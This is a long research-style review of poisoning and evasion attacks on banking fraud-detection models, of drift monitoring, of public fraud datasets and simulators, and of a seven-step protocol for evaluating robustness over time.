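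Retraining the detectors every week rather than every two weeks made no substantial difference to most results. The exception was a neural network facing an attacker with full knowledge. Losses were €729,000 to €914,000 with weekly updates and €461,000 to €555,000 with fortnightly ones.

The study measures the money stolen, which grew by an average of 21% to 128% a week when the attacker had partial or no knowledge. It does not report how far recall fell. The attacker planned to raise the amounts anyway, and the study has no detector without retraining for comparison. The results therefore show that retraining failed to stop the attacks, but not how much it helped them.

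The number of poisoned examples also raises doubt about how the attack worked. The paper gives accepted frauds as a share of all transfers, which works out to only 55 to 114 transfers for these attackers. The training data held thousands of correctly labelled frauds, and recent transfers had at most about double weight. Such a small number of poisoned examples seems unlikely to move a model's decision boundary very far.

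The attack more plausibly works through the victim's own transaction history. As in romance scams, each accepted payment can raise the customer's average, and here it also makes the criminal's account a familiar recipient. Neither change requires retraining, which would explain why the update interval mattered so little. Paladini and colleagues say the detector becomes accustomed to the attacker, but their experiments can't separate the effect of the changed history from that of retraining.

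The update interval mattered more in Ventura's 2021–22 master's thesis, *Improving Poisoning Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*. Ventura's attacker could control more features and targeted 15 customers of the same kind of bank. The table shows the money stolen from domestic customers, averaged over eight detectors.

| Attacker's knowledge | Weekly retraining | Fortnightly retraining |
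|---|---|---|
| Full | €8.5 million | €2.0 million |
| Partial | €1.7 million | €1.2 million |
| None | €1.2 million | €1.2 million |

Ventura attributes the larger thefts under weekly updates to faster poisoning. However, the attacker makes one round of thefts per update, so weekly updates also give the attacker eight chances to raise the amounts instead of four. A fair comparison would let the attacker act equally often under both policies.

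Both studies also assume that victims never report the thefts, so an attack on a customer ends only when the detector flags a transfer or the simulation finishes. In the full-knowledge case with weekly updates, 11 domestic customers lose an average of about €775,000 each, in a dataset where the average transfer is about €1,800. Reports from real customers would stop the thefts and correct some labels, so the simulated losses are closer to a worst case than to a forecast.

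A much-quoted result from insurance is even less relevant. The survey *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026) reports that flipping 5% of the labels cut a model's recall on fraudulent claims from 88% to 47%. The experiment, in *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models* (2025), also lowered accuracy from 97.2% to 74.5%. Missed frauds alone could explain the drop in accuracy only if more than half of all claims were fraudulent, so the poisoned model must have flagged many genuine claims too. Unreported payment frauds should instead make a model raise fewer alerts.

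### Which defences reduced the losses?

Paladini and colleagues tested a form of adversarial training. Before each model update, the bank takes random genuine transfers, keeps the amount and time, and changes details such as the recipient and the internet connection. If the model accepts an altered transfer, the bank labels it as fraud and adds it to the training data.

Against attackers with no knowledge of the system, the defence cut the money stolen by 99% for XGBoost, 93% for the random forest and 57% for the neural network, but by only 6% for a detector that used active learning. When the attacker knew everything, including the defence, the money stolen fell by 18% to 84%, but the detectors almost never caught a fraud.

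The defence worked mainly by stopping an attacker's first attempt. Once a fraud had got through, later ones were harder to stop. With one attack strategy against a support vector machine, the defence cut total losses by 91%, but the weekly growth in theft from the remaining victims nearly doubled.

The defence increased false alarms by 13% to 83%, depending on the model. The undefended detectors already flagged 4% to 9% of genuine transfers, or roughly 165 to 350 a day at this bank. Carminati's team had earlier assumed that bank staff could inspect about 1% of transfers, so even the undefended detectors would have flagged more than staff could handle. With a realistic limit on alerts, both the losses and the defence's benefit could be quite different.

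Two standard defences achieved little. One removes unusual examples from the training data, but these frauds aren't unusual because they imitate the customer. The other, adversarial training with the fast gradient sign method, prepared the neural network for a different attack and changed its average losses by between −6% and +13%.

### Why error tracking can miss an attack

Many banks could respond to drift by retraining only when a monitor raises an alarm. The monitor, or drift detector, either compares recent data with reference data or tracks the model's errors. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) describes a common design with two alarm levels. The system starts saving recent cases to train a replacement model at the lower level, and switches to the replacement at the higher one.

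Label delay weakens error tracking because a missed fraud counts as a correct decision until someone reports it. In the worked example, the bank's error rate on these transfers was 3% in the old data. During the attack it rose to 10% and losses more than tripled, but with 10 reports the monitor would show 1%, an apparent improvement.

*Online AutoML* (2026) tested an error-based detector on poisoned network traffic from internet-connected devices. None of the detector's alarms coincided with a sample whose label the attacker had flipped. When the attacker added noise to the features instead, one of 24 alarms in one set-up coincided with a poisoned sample. Alarms can come some time after the samples that cause them, so these results don't prove that the detector missed the attacks. They do suggest that investigators can't use the timing of an alarm to find the poisoned data.

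Attackers could also cause false alarms. Korycki and Krawczyk warn that planted data can trigger a needless update, disrupt adaptation to real drift or use up the labelling budget. They propose a detector that learns the structure of the data and resists small groups of corrupted cases, and they report that it was highly robust on benchmark streams. But they assume that attacks usually make up a small part of the data, while real drift spreads over time. In payments, a new type of fraud is also a small part of the data, so a detector that discounts small groups might miss a change the bank needs to see.

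### Which drifts do window comparisons miss?

Comparing recent payments with older ones needs no labels, but it has blind spots of its own. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, worked out exactly which drifts such a comparison misses, even with unlimited data. Suppose that payments at time t are a mixture of two distributions, P and Q:

D(t) = f(t) · P + (1 − f(t)) · Q

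The detector misses the drift if the average of f is the same in both windows in every comparison. For example, if a bank compares the last seven days with the seven before, any weekly pattern appears equally in both windows, so frauds that come every Saturday at a steady rate would raise no alarm after the first weeks. If the bank instead compares each week with a fixed reference period, a gang that was already active in that period can become part of the baseline.

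Hinder and colleagues tested the theory on artificial streams of 1,000 points, with 500 runs of each set-up, and the results matched their predictions in all but one case. They also show that combining detectors leaves fewer blind spots. For example, a drift that escapes both a seven-day and a ten-day comparison must repeat every seven days and every ten days, and therefore every day. Detectors that look for any change inside a single window don't have this weakness.

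A drift detector that misses regular changes is sometimes useful. On pressure data from a water network, a detector with a one-week window did not react to weekends and mainly detected the leak. A bank could use a one-week window to avoid an alarm every Saturday, but it might miss fraud that follows a weekly pattern.

Tests that check one feature at a time, such as the population stability index, can also miss changes in how features relate to each other. If large payments moved from day to night and small ones from night to day, the distributions of amount and hour could both stay the same. Still, most fraudsters would not need such careful patterns, because fraud is too rare for a change of method to stand out in overall traffic.

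### Should monitors assume an attacker?

Sethi and Kantardzic argue that the drift an adversary causes depends on the classifier in use. They tested a label-free monitor that counts cases near the decision boundary, where the model is uncertain. Their simulated attackers discarded any attack they were unsure of, so the remaining attacks fell far from the boundary. The monitor missed the attack in all four datasets.

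Their alternative is to keep a second model hidden and split the features between the two, so that a successful attack on the model in use makes them disagree. On phishing web page data, accuracy over the whole stream was 69% without updates, 91% with the two models and 94% with a monitor that received every label immediately. The two models needed labels for 2.5% of cases. When the simulation repeated the attack five times, the two models detected every attack in all four datasets, using labels for 5% to 7% of cases.

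None of the data were payments, and half the cases in these streams were malicious. At a fraud rate of 0.2%, ordinary disagreements between the models could easily outnumber those caused by fraud. Splitting the features could also weaken the model that makes the decisions, unless each half is informative enough on its own.

Newer work on malware supports the idea of a separate monitor. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, attacked a classifier and a drift detector together. Analysts inspected the 500 most drifted files, so an attack had to fool the classifier and stay out of that group. Larger changes to the malware usually worked better against the classifier alone, with success on one dataset rising from 78% to 100%. When the drift detector was also in place, they could work worse because they made the malware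 look unlike anything in the training data. Adding more poisoned examples could also make the attack less successful.

Protection depended on how the monitor worked. One monitor was much easier to evade when it used the classifier's own internal representation than when it used a separately trained network. The analysts also inspected 8% to 12% of files, a far larger share than a fraud team could. A team that checks 100 of 200,000 payments inspects 0.05%.

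### Updating quickly or updating safely

Retraining quickly on unverified labels lets attackers shape the new model, but updating slowly leaves a stale one in use. Waiting until labels mature avoids most mislabelled frauds, but in the worked example the old model would keep accepting the gang's transfers in the meantime. Waiting also lowered card precision in experiments by Dal Pozzolo's team. The team did not attack the models, so the protection that waiting gives against poisoning is untested.

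Their best arrangement, which averaged a model trained on investigators' answers with one trained on delayed labels, could be a compromise. Investigators have checked every case in the first model's data, so it can't contain unreported frauds labelled as genuine payments. But it also leaves out any fraud that never triggers an alert.

Random checks of accepted payments could fill that gap, but a team needs many checks to find each fraud when fraud is rare. If 0.1% of accepted payments are fraudulent and the team checks 10 accepted payments a day, it will find about one fraud every 100 days. Checks on a suspicious group work much better. In the worked example, 50 random checks among the 1,000 new transfers would find about five frauds, with a 99.5% chance of finding at least one.

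Disagreement between two models could show which cases to label. On artificial data with 10% malicious cases, Sethi and Kantardzic raised the malicious share of their labelled sample to 43% by choosing cases on which the models disagreed. In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) propose cleaning poisoned training data with a small set of expert-verified examples. Neither study tests its method on payment fraud.

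Another safeguard is to compare each new model with an old one that the bank trusts. Comparing it only with the previous version could miss a slow attack. If every fortnightly update let the largest accepted transfer grow by 5%, each comparison would show a small change, but after a year the limit would be 3.6 times higher. The Politecnico studies did not test this safeguard. Natural drift would also make the two models differ, so a bank shouldn't reject the new one for that alone. It could send investigators a sample of the payments that only the old model would have flagged, and retrain after they have checked them.

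## Which datasets cover enough time, and what can stand in for missing months?

Researchers using public fraud data have to choose between real payments and complete card histories. The real datasets hide who paid or what the features mean. Simulated datasets include this information, but they contain only behaviour that someone programmed.

The table compares seven datasets. IEEE-CIS holds online payments that the company Vesta released for a 2019 competition. *Privacy-Preserving Credit Card Fraud Detection using Homomorphic Encryption* (2022) counts 590,540 payments in the dataset, 20,663 of them fraudulent. The Bank Account Fraud suite, introduced by Jesus, Pombal and colleagues (2022) in *Turning the Tables*, covers applications to open an account. Elliptic covers Bitcoin transactions, and PaySim simulates mobile money transfers. The other three simulate card payments: Sparkov, CardSim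 by Allen (2025) of the Federal Reserve Board, and the program in the Fraud Detection Handbook's *Transaction data simulator*.

| Dataset | Period | Frauds | Real or simulated | Timestamps | Customer identifiers | Readable features | Fit for realistic attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS | About 6 months | 20,663 | Real | Seconds from an undisclosed start | Partial card code | Some | Weak |
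| Bank Account Fraud | 8 months, year not given | About 11,000 in the base set | Generated from real records | Month only | None | Yes | Only for false statements on applications |
| Elliptic | 49 steps of about two weeks | About 4,500 | Real | Step number only | None | No | Poor |
| PaySim | 30 days | 8,213 | Simulated | Simulated hours | Yes, but most senders appear once | Yes | Weak |
| Handbook simulator | 183 days, adjustable | 14,681 | Simulated | Full | Yes | Yes | Good for testing methods |
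| Sparkov | 2 years | 258 to 592 a month | Simulated | Full | Yes | Yes | Good for testing methods |
| CardSim | 365 days, adjustable | About 31,600 | Simulated | Full | Yes | Yes | Weak, because features determine the label |

*SilIF* (2026) gives the length of the Sparkov dataset as two years, while *Fraud Dataset Benchmark and Applications* (Grover, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives it as six months. Two years is more plausible, because the full set has 1,852,394 payments by 999 customers, and six months would mean about ten payments per customer per day.

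### Why the columns matter

The length of time a dataset covers determines how many test windows a researcher gets. If three of six months go to training and one is left out to allow for late labels, only two monthly windows remain. The simplest way to tell seasonal change from model ageing is to compare the same month in different years, which takes more than a year of data. Only Elliptic and Sparkov are that long.

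Joining old datasets doesn't produce one that covers a longer period. *Harmonized Multi-Source Fraud Transaction Dataset for Benchmarking Synthetic Data Generation Methods* (2026) combines IEEE-CIS, PaySim and the 2013 card data into a set of 5,000 payments, half of them fraudulent. The timestamps in the three sources have no common starting point. Even with real dates, a difference between the sources could come from the country, the type of payment or the labelling rather than drift.

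The number of frauds in each window limits how precisely a researcher can measure recall. IEEE-CIS has about 3,400 frauds a month, well above the roughly 240 needed to detect a moderate change in attack strength under the earlier score model. But Allen explains that after a first fraud report, Vesta labelled every later transaction on the account as fraud until the account closed or 120 days had passed. One theft can therefore produce many transactions labelled as fraud, and a model can score well by recognising an account it has already seen with that label.

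Timestamps let a researcher train on earlier payments and test on later ones, leaving a gap between them because fraud labels arrive late. IEEE-CIS preserves the order and spacing of payments but omits the calendar date, so researchers can't match a jump in fraud to Christmas or a rule change. The Bank Account Fraud suite gives only the month, so they can't leave a two-week gap. Grover and colleagues added random timestamps to datasets that had none, because some software requires them. Splitting such a dataset by time is the same as splitting it at random.

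Customer identifiers let a researcher recalculate aggregated features after an attack. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Baseline feature transformation* uses them to compute each customer's average spending and number of payments over three time windows. Melo and colleagues worked out that changing one payment also changes the totals and averages that include it. A researcher who can't find the card's other payments can change the amount but can't update the average to match, and so tests a record that no card could produce.

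IEEE-CIS has this problem. Vesta supplied its counts and time gaps already calculated and did not fully explain them. *SilIF* uses a field called card1 as the customer identifier, but in the data used for *Synthetic Tabular Generators Fail to Preserve Behavioral Fraud Patterns* (Sajja, 2026), one card1 value covers 14,932 payments. That is about 100 payments a day, so the value must cover many cards. Grover and colleagues instead followed the competition's winner and built an identifier from the card, address, time and one of Vesta's time features. Any mistake in that identifier would merge two customers' histories or split one customer's history.

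Identifiers are also useless without repeat customers. Another dataset Sajja used has 151,112 online purchases with device and internet addresses, but only one purchase per user.

If researchers know what a feature means, they can judge whether a thief could change it. A thief can choose a smaller transaction amount, for example, but nobody outside Vesta can say what it would take to change one of the 339 columns that the company engineered and did not explain.

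### How simulators define fraud

An attack on simulated data can change whether a payment counts as fraud at all. The Handbook's simulator creates fraud in three ways:

- It labels every payment above 220 as fraud.
- Each day it picks two terminals and labels all their payments as fraud for 28 days.
- Each day it picks three customers, multiplies a third of their payments by five for the next 14 days, and labels those as fraud.

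If an attacker lowers a payment from 250 to 200, it no longer counts as fraud under the first rule. A researcher can leave out the frauds from that rule, since they make up only 978 of the 14,681.

The problem affects every fraud in CardSim. The simulator generates ordinary payments, then calculates the odds of fraud for each one from its card type, location type, amount, distance and time of day:

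odds of fraud = prior odds × LR(card) × LR(location) × LR(amount) × LR(distance) × LR(time)

Each likelihood ratio (LR) is the share of frauds that have a given value divided by the share of genuine payments that have it. In Allen's settings, 63% of frauds and about 36% of genuine payments are remote, so a remote payment multiplies the odds of fraud by about 1.8. The simulator ranks all payments by these odds and labels the top 1% as fraud.

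CardSim's formula labels the top 1% of payments as fraud, so a payment altered to look ordinary would count as genuine. If a researcher keeps the original label, the test measures how well the model has copied the formula. CardSim also doesn't simulate a thief using one card several times, so it can't be used to test how an attack affects later payments.

In PaySim, fraudsters take over accounts, transfer the money out and withdraw it, according to the description on Baselight. A test on PaySim can show whether a model detects this sequence, but real criminals could depart from it by leaving half the balance or waiting a week.

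### Resampling towards an expected mix

Researchers who expect a type of customer to become more common can build a test set with more of those customers. *ChequeMark* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does this with simulated data on businesses that deposit cheques after hours. It increases accounts less than 18 months old from 5.6% to 20.7% of the test set while keeping the fraud rate at 2.57%. It compares XGBoost alone with a combination of XGBoost, an isolation forest and a graph network.

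The combination and XGBoost each caught 83 of 88 fraudulent clients in the ordinary test set. In the resampled one, the combination caught 80 and XGBoost 79. Xu and colleagues present this one-client difference as evidence that the combination is more robust.

The resampled set is also hard to interpret. Judging by its error rates, it has the same 3,418 clients as the ordinary set, so it needs about 700 new accounts, compared with about 190 in the ordinary set. If the extra 500 or so came from the training data and the researchers did not retrain the models, the models had already seen those clients' labels.

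Even a clean version of this test would reveal little that the original test set could not. At a fixed threshold, recall on any mix is a weighted average:

recall = s · recall(new accounts) + (1 − s) · recall(older accounts)

Here s is the share of frauds that come from new accounts. If a model catches 70% of frauds on new accounts and 95% on older ones, its overall recall is 92.5% when s is 10% and 85% when s is 40%. Reporting recall for each group lets readers calculate overall recall for any value of s they expect, and the same formula works for robust recall.

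Resampling can therefore show the effect of known groups becoming more or less common. It assumes that behaviour within each group stays the same, so it can't represent a new kind of fraud on new accounts. If the alert budget is fixed, the threshold may also change, and the researcher would have to rank the resampled cases again.

### Drift that the researcher invents

Simulated drift can also change how fraud looks. In one variant of the Bank Account Fraud suite, Jesus and colleagues added two columns that helped models find fraud in one age group for six months and then stopped helping. Models trained on those six months did much worse in the last two months than models trained on a variant where the columns kept helping. Jesus and colleagues compare the change to fraudsters learning to get around a feature.

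Some decline was certain because the researchers removed a signal the models had learned to use, but the test still helps identify which models rely on it most. The best models on the base dataset were not always the best on the variants that changed over time.

It gives no evidence that real fraud will change in this way. Suppose a researcher invents a drift in which thieves switch to small purchases. Model A catches 90% of frauds without the drift and 50% with it, and model B catches 80% and 75%. If p is the probability that the drift happens, B has the higher expected recall when

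0.75p + 0.80(1 − p) > 0.50p + 0.90(1 − p)

which means p > 0.29. The simulation supplies the four recall figures but says nothing about p, because the researcher chose the drift before running it. A thousand more runs would make the recall figures more precise and leave p as uncertain as before. Someone who thinks p is 10% should choose A, and someone who thinks it is 50% should choose B, without disagreeing about any result.

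A simulator fitted to real data has the same limit. Allen based CardSim's spending patterns on American payment diaries for 2022 and 2023, but the simulated customers never change their behaviour. A user can change the settings partway through a simulation, but the new settings are the user's assumptions.

Evidence about p has to come from records of real change. A simulated drop can be set to the size of a recorded one, such as the recent fall in fraud under Europe's trusted-payee exemption, but this doesn't show that the next change will be similar.

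Failing a drift test is informative even if that drift never happens. Model A's fall to 50%, for example, shows that it depends heavily on purchase size. Passing shows only that a model can handle the particular drift the researcher tried.

Researchers also need to check that a simulator produces the drift they intended. Allen set the remote share of frauds to 63%, but 75% of the simulated frauds were remote, partly because the ranking favours values that are common among frauds. The Handbook's simulator produces fewer frauds in its first month because the 28-day and 14-day schemes are still building up, so a test that used that month as its early period would find a prior shift caused by the simulator starting up.

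### Synthetic data fitted to real records

Another approach is to train a generator on private records and publish its output. Jesus and colleagues used CTGAN, in which one neural network generates records and another classifies records as real or generated. The table shows the share of frauds that models caught while wrongly flagging 5% of genuine applications.

| Training data | Test data | Recall |
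|---|---|---|
| Real | Real | 75.4% |
| Generated | Real | 62.7% |
| Generated | Generated | 56.0% |
| Real | Generated | 37.2% |

A model trained on real applications caught only half as many frauds in the generated data as in the real data, so the generator must have changed what fraud looks like. The noise added for privacy explains only part of the loss, since recall was still about 70% on real data with that noise.

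The suite reproduces at least some of the bank's real changes over time. CTGAN has no built-in way to model time, so the researchers gave it the month as an ordinary column. They then sampled its output to match the bank's share of applications and fraud rate for each month, so the prior shift (the change in fraud rate between months) is close to the original. It is less clear whether the features drift as they did at the bank, because the published similarity measures pool all the months.

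Generators lose more of the real data's patterns when the data are sequences of payments. Sajja fitted four generators to IEEE-CIS and checked whether the output kept the rapid bursts of payments typical of fraud. The errors were 24 to 39 times larger than the differences between two random halves of the real data. That ratio depends on the sample size, but the absolute errors were also large. The share of fraudulent cards that triggered typical rules, such as more than three payments in an hour, was off by an average of 22 to 25 percentage points.

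Part of this was unavoidable because the generators create each payment separately and without a card number, so Sajja assigned the payments to invented cards at random. Sajja also treated each card1 value as one card, so some bursts in the real data may combine payments from several customers.

The missing bursts would distort an attack test. A thief can evade a rule about rapid payments by slowing down, but the generated data already lacks many of those rapid payments, so slowing down would appear to gain the thief little.

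A generator also can't supply data for months outside its training data. One fitted to February through September could produce a million more applications for September, but any it produced for October would be guesses.

### Studies inside banks

Bank records contain the dates, identifiers and features that public data lack, but studies of them often cover only a few months. *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions* (2022) used eight months of applications to a large European bank. *Using Knowledge Distillation to improve interpretable models in a retail banking context* (2022) had hundreds of millions of transactions but kept five months of payments to one French retailer, partly because fraudsters change their techniques over time. That choice removed much of the drift needed to study how models age and left about 700 frauds, or 140 a month.

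A joint study could follow the same change across several banks, which no single bank's data could show. If a type of fraud appeared at all of them in the same week, a new criminal method or a change in payment rules would be a likely cause. If it fell at one bank after a model update and rose at another, the thieves had probably moved to the second bank.

Outsiders can't rerun an analysis of private records, so they would have to trust the results. *Topology-Agnostic Detection of Temporal Money Laundering Flows in Billion-Scale Transactions* (2023) analysed about 1.1 billion transactions from five Dutch banks. It withholds most details of the data but provides code with a small example dataset, so others can check the method but not the findings.

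Banks also label fraud differently, as Allen notes, so a difference in recall between two banks may reflect their record-keeping. And their records come from periods when a detector was already in use, so nobody knows what the blocked thieves would have tried next if their payments had gone through.

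## How should an adversarial evaluation across time be run?

There seems to be no standard procedure for attacking a fraud model in several collection windows. The seven steps here combine rules from fraud detection, malware research and work on image classifiers. Nobody appears to have tried the full sequence on payment data, and some of the advice is supported only by argument.

### 1. State the claim and the attacker

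A claim about robustness should specify the test period, the model's update policy and what the attacker can do. Without these details, a claim such as "the model resists evasion" is too vague for an experiment to refute. A testable claim would be that, from August to December, a model retrained monthly and limited to 100 alerts a day catches at least 60% of frauds each month, even if thieves change the amount, shop and time of their payments. A single month below 60% would refute it.

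The advice to describe the attacker comes from research on image classifiers. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask researchers to state the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. A card thief's goal might be to take €5,000 before the bank blocks the cards. The thief might have seen one leaked month of payments. Their capabilities would include which payment fields they can change, how many cards they have and how many attempts they can make.

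Researchers disagree about how much the attacker should know. Carlini and colleagues assume the attacker knows everything about the defence except secrets that the defender can easily replace after a leak and that attackers can't extract by querying the system. A bank's list of features isn't such a secret, because replacing it means rebuilding the model. Lunghi and colleagues, who study card fraud, assume the attacker knows much less. Testing against both the less informed and the fully informed attacker is worthwhile, since the first is closer to today's thieves and testing against the second shows how much damage a leak could do.

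*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found that more than half used a threat model that was at least partly inappropriate.

### 2. Split by time and hide what the bank would not yet know

Kan and colleagues wrote three rules for testing malware detectors, and all three carry over to payments:

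- Every training example is older than every test example.
- In each test period, the malicious and harmless examples come from the same dates.
- The share of malicious examples in the test data is close to the real share.

One of their detectors had an F1 of 0.85 when they split the apps at random and 0.47 when they followed the rules. Breaking the rules can also lower the score. The same detector's F1 was 0.30 when the harmless and malicious apps came from different periods.

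A fraud researcher could easily break the second rule by adding old frauds to a recent dataset that has too few. The model might then learn to tell 2013 transactions from 2025 ones. Arp and colleagues show a similar problem with apps from different sources. A detector's recall was 0.96 when the malicious apps came from Chinese app stores and the harmless ones from Google Play, but 0.85 when both came from Google Play. One of the five strongest signals of a harmless app was the address play.google.com.

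The third rule applies only to test data. Kan and colleagues let researchers change the share of malware in the training data, but this can add many false alarms for little gain. Raising the share from about 10% to 55% improved one detector's AUT for F1 from 0.50 to 0.51 but increased its false alarms from 3,201 to 12,053. If a payment file is too large to score in full, a researcher can keep every fraud and a random tenth of the genuine payments, then count each sampled genuine payment ten times when setting the threshold.

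The split also needs a gap for label delay. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Validation strategies* places a delay period between the training and test periods and excludes that period's payments from training. The handbook's *Baseline fraud detection system* uses a one-week delay and calls this simplistic. The most realistic test would make each label available on the date the bank learned it. Without those dates, a researcher can repeat the test with gaps of one, four and thirteen weeks to see how much the length of the gap affects the results.

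The label delay has to apply during training as well as testing. *Temporal Leakage Distorts the TGB Node Affinity Leaderboard* (2026), an audit of a benchmark for networks that change over time, explains that a model trained with immediate labels learns to rely on them. Withholding them only in the test therefore measures the mismatch between training and testing as well as the effect of the leaked labels. In fraud detection, for example, a feature might be the share of a shop's payments that were fraudulent last week. If the training data include last week's frauds but the test data can't, the model will rely on a feature that has become much less informative.

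Researchers should fit everything else on past data too, including scaling, principal components, feature selection and oversampling. Arp and colleagues recommend setting the test data aside early and keeping them for the final evaluation. They found data snooping at least partly present in 73% of the papers, meaning that models were trained on information unavailable in practice. They also warn against dropping test cases with uncertain labels. For disputed payments that a bank never resolved, a researcher could calculate recall twice, counting them first as fraud and then as genuine.

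The evaluation should be repeated on several time splits, because the result depends on the dates. In prequential validation, the researcher moves the training and validation periods back by one block each time. The Handbook did this for four weeks of simulated payments with a simple decision tree. Average precision (the area under the precision-recall curve) ranged from 0.52 to 0.58, with a standard deviation of 0.022. When it retrained the tree on random samples from one week and always tested it on the same later week, the standard deviation was only 0.006, so that method misses most of the variation between weeks.

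The variation can be larger in real systems. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2026) used eight time-ordered splits to test a detector of attacks on electricity networks. The detector's F1, averaged over the classes, ranged from 0.77 to 0.97 with a mean of 0.88, and tended to be lower for later dates. The study's single split gave 0.80, near the bottom of that range.

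### 3. Choose the model on a later period, then use the newest data

Model settings and thresholds should be chosen using data from a validation period between the training and test periods. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) makes both choices without test data, because selecting a model version by its test results tunes it to the test period.

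The metric used to select a model also matters. The Handbook compared decision trees with depths from 2 to 50. The deepest tree had the best ROC-AUC in the validation week, but its average precision in the test week was 0.31. The tree with the best average precision in the validation week had a depth of 3 and scored 0.56 on the same metric in the test week, where the best tree scored 0.59.

Validating on the latest data leaves only older data for training, which can lower performance. Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, measured this effect on a benchmark that includes tasks such as predicting delivery and cooking times. They always tested on data from after the training date and changed only how they split the earlier data into training and validation sets. With the validation set held fixed, training on data closer to the test period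 improved performance by 1.62% on average. Making the gap between training and validation more like the gap between training and testing improved it by 0.59%.

One proposed split trains on the newest data and validates on older data. It performed 2.18% better than the usual arrangement, and a random split of the earlier data performed 2.17% better. But the random split increased the standard deviation of the results by 154%, while the proposed split increased it by 17%.

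Fraud labels arrive late, which sets a minimum gap between training and testing. An older validation set also can't show how well a model detects a fraud type that appeared last month. A reasonable compromise is to choose the settings on a later validation period, then refit the chosen model on all payments whose labels are available by the training date, including those from the validation period. This leaves the refitted model itself unvalidated.

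If the study's main result is robust recall, the researcher should also attack the candidate models in the validation period. Selecting on clean recall alone could discard the most robust candidate before the test.

### 4. Fix three dates separately

An adversarial test involves the dates when the model's training data end, the attacker's knowledge ends and the attack takes place. A random split of one short dataset makes all three the same. A researcher who separates them can change one at a time, as in this example, which leaves a month's gap for labels that arrive late.

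| Model's training data end in | Attacker's data end in | Attack happens in | What the run is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | June | August | Starting point |
| June | June | December | Both model and attacker are out of date |
| June | October | December | Value of newer data to the attacker |
| October | June | December | Value of retraining against an outdated attacker |
| October | October | December | Both are up to date |

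Carminati and colleagues changed only the date of the attacker's data in their bank test, while *REPLICANT* varied the training years of both the surrogate and the malware detector.

A model's age is the time between its training date and the attack date, so an evaluation can't change the age without changing at least one of those dates. Testing the June and October models on the same December frauds separates the effect of age from how hard that month's frauds are to detect.

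The attacker's data should also come from different customers than the detector's. If the surrogate and the detector learn from the same cards, the test gives the attacker part of the bank's training data, even when the transactions come from different periods.

### 5. Run the old attack and a refitted one

In each period, the researcher runs the original attack unchanged and a new attack developed against the current detector. Both attacks have the same limits on cards, attempts and changes to each payment.

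Suppose the original attack hides 40% of detected frauds in August. By December the bank has retrained the model several times, and the same attack hides only 10%. If an attack refitted to the December model hides 38%, retraining has blocked one pattern but left the model almost as easy to fool. If the refitted attack also hides 10%, the model has become harder to fool within those limits. A study that ran only the old attack would get 10% in both cases. Carlini and colleagues consider tests against attackers who don't adapt to the defence of very limited use.

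The limits on attempts have to be equal, because more attempts could make the refitted attack look better even if the model had not changed. The evaluation should also count declined attempts separately. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) point out in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* that flagged queries are worse for an attacker than accepted ones, since they can lead to a suspended account. Their attacks cut the number of flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3, but some needed many more queries overall.

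Suppose two attacks both end up hiding 40% of frauds, but one makes 100 attempts, of which 60 fail, and the other makes 300, of which 15 fail. The first is more dangerous if the thief is in a hurry, and the second if the thief has few cards. FRAUD-RLA lets its designers balance the quality of an attack pattern against the time taken to find it, so researchers can report success after different numbers of attempts.

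The changes must also make sense for each field. Niewzwaag and colleagues call for attacks that limit the total change and respect the meaning of the data, for instance by using only whole numbers in fields that require them. In payments, the attack should alter the raw transaction, and the researcher should then recalculate every feature that depends on it.

When several attacks hide different frauds, Carlini and colleagues recommend counting a fraud as hidden if any of the attacks hides it. If the old attack hides 30 of 100 detected frauds, the refitted one hides 35, and both hide the same 20, then at least one attack hides 45. A thief with a single attempt per card couldn't know which attack to choose, so 45% is a worst case and 35% is closer to what one attack would achieve.

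### 6. Compare three ways of maintaining the model

The three policies to compare are freezing the model, retraining it on new labels, and retraining it on new labels plus attacked examples. All three need the same alert budget and should face the same frauds. The two retrained models should also be updated on the same dates and use the same transaction history. The Handbook usually discards older payments because of drift, while *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection* retrains each month on a growing history. Either approach is acceptable if the study states which it uses.

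Evaluations should compare retraining policies by their scores in the same period, because percentage declines can mislead. Ozechi's models lost between 24% and 30% of their F1 from the first window to the last. The frozen model had the smallest decline, at 24%, but the retrained models still scored higher.

A simulation should account for the poisoning that retraining can cause by adding each successful fraud to the next training set as a genuine payment until its report date. Comparing a run where the attack occurs only in the final test period with one where it occurs throughout the study would show how much harm poisoning adds to the harm from evasion.

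If a bank retrains only when a monitor raises an alarm, the test should include the monitor. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes the risk of attacks that leave the distribution of features looking normal, and such an attack might never trigger an update.

The adversarially trained model must be tested against at least one attack not used in its training, because it may have learned only to recognise the attack it was trained on. Carlini and colleagues also warn about gradient masking, where training leaves the model's gradients pointing in directions that don't help an attacker. Attacks that follow the gradients then fail, even though inputs that would fool the model still exist. They say researchers should never use the fast gradient sign method as their only attack, because a model can learn to resist it while remaining weak against others.

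### 7. Report every period, then the summary

For each period, a study should give the number of frauds, the number detected without an attack and the number still detected under attack. Readers can calculate the other figures from these counts. Here is an invented example for a frozen model, with 95% Wilson intervals in brackets.

| | January | December |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds | 400 | 400 |
| Detected without an attack | 360 | 280 |
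| Detected under attack | 270 | 140 |
| Clean recall | 90% (87–93%) | 70% (65–74%) |
| Robust recall | 67.5% (63–72%) | 35% (30–40%) |
| Attack success rate | 25% (21–30%) | 50% (44–56%) |

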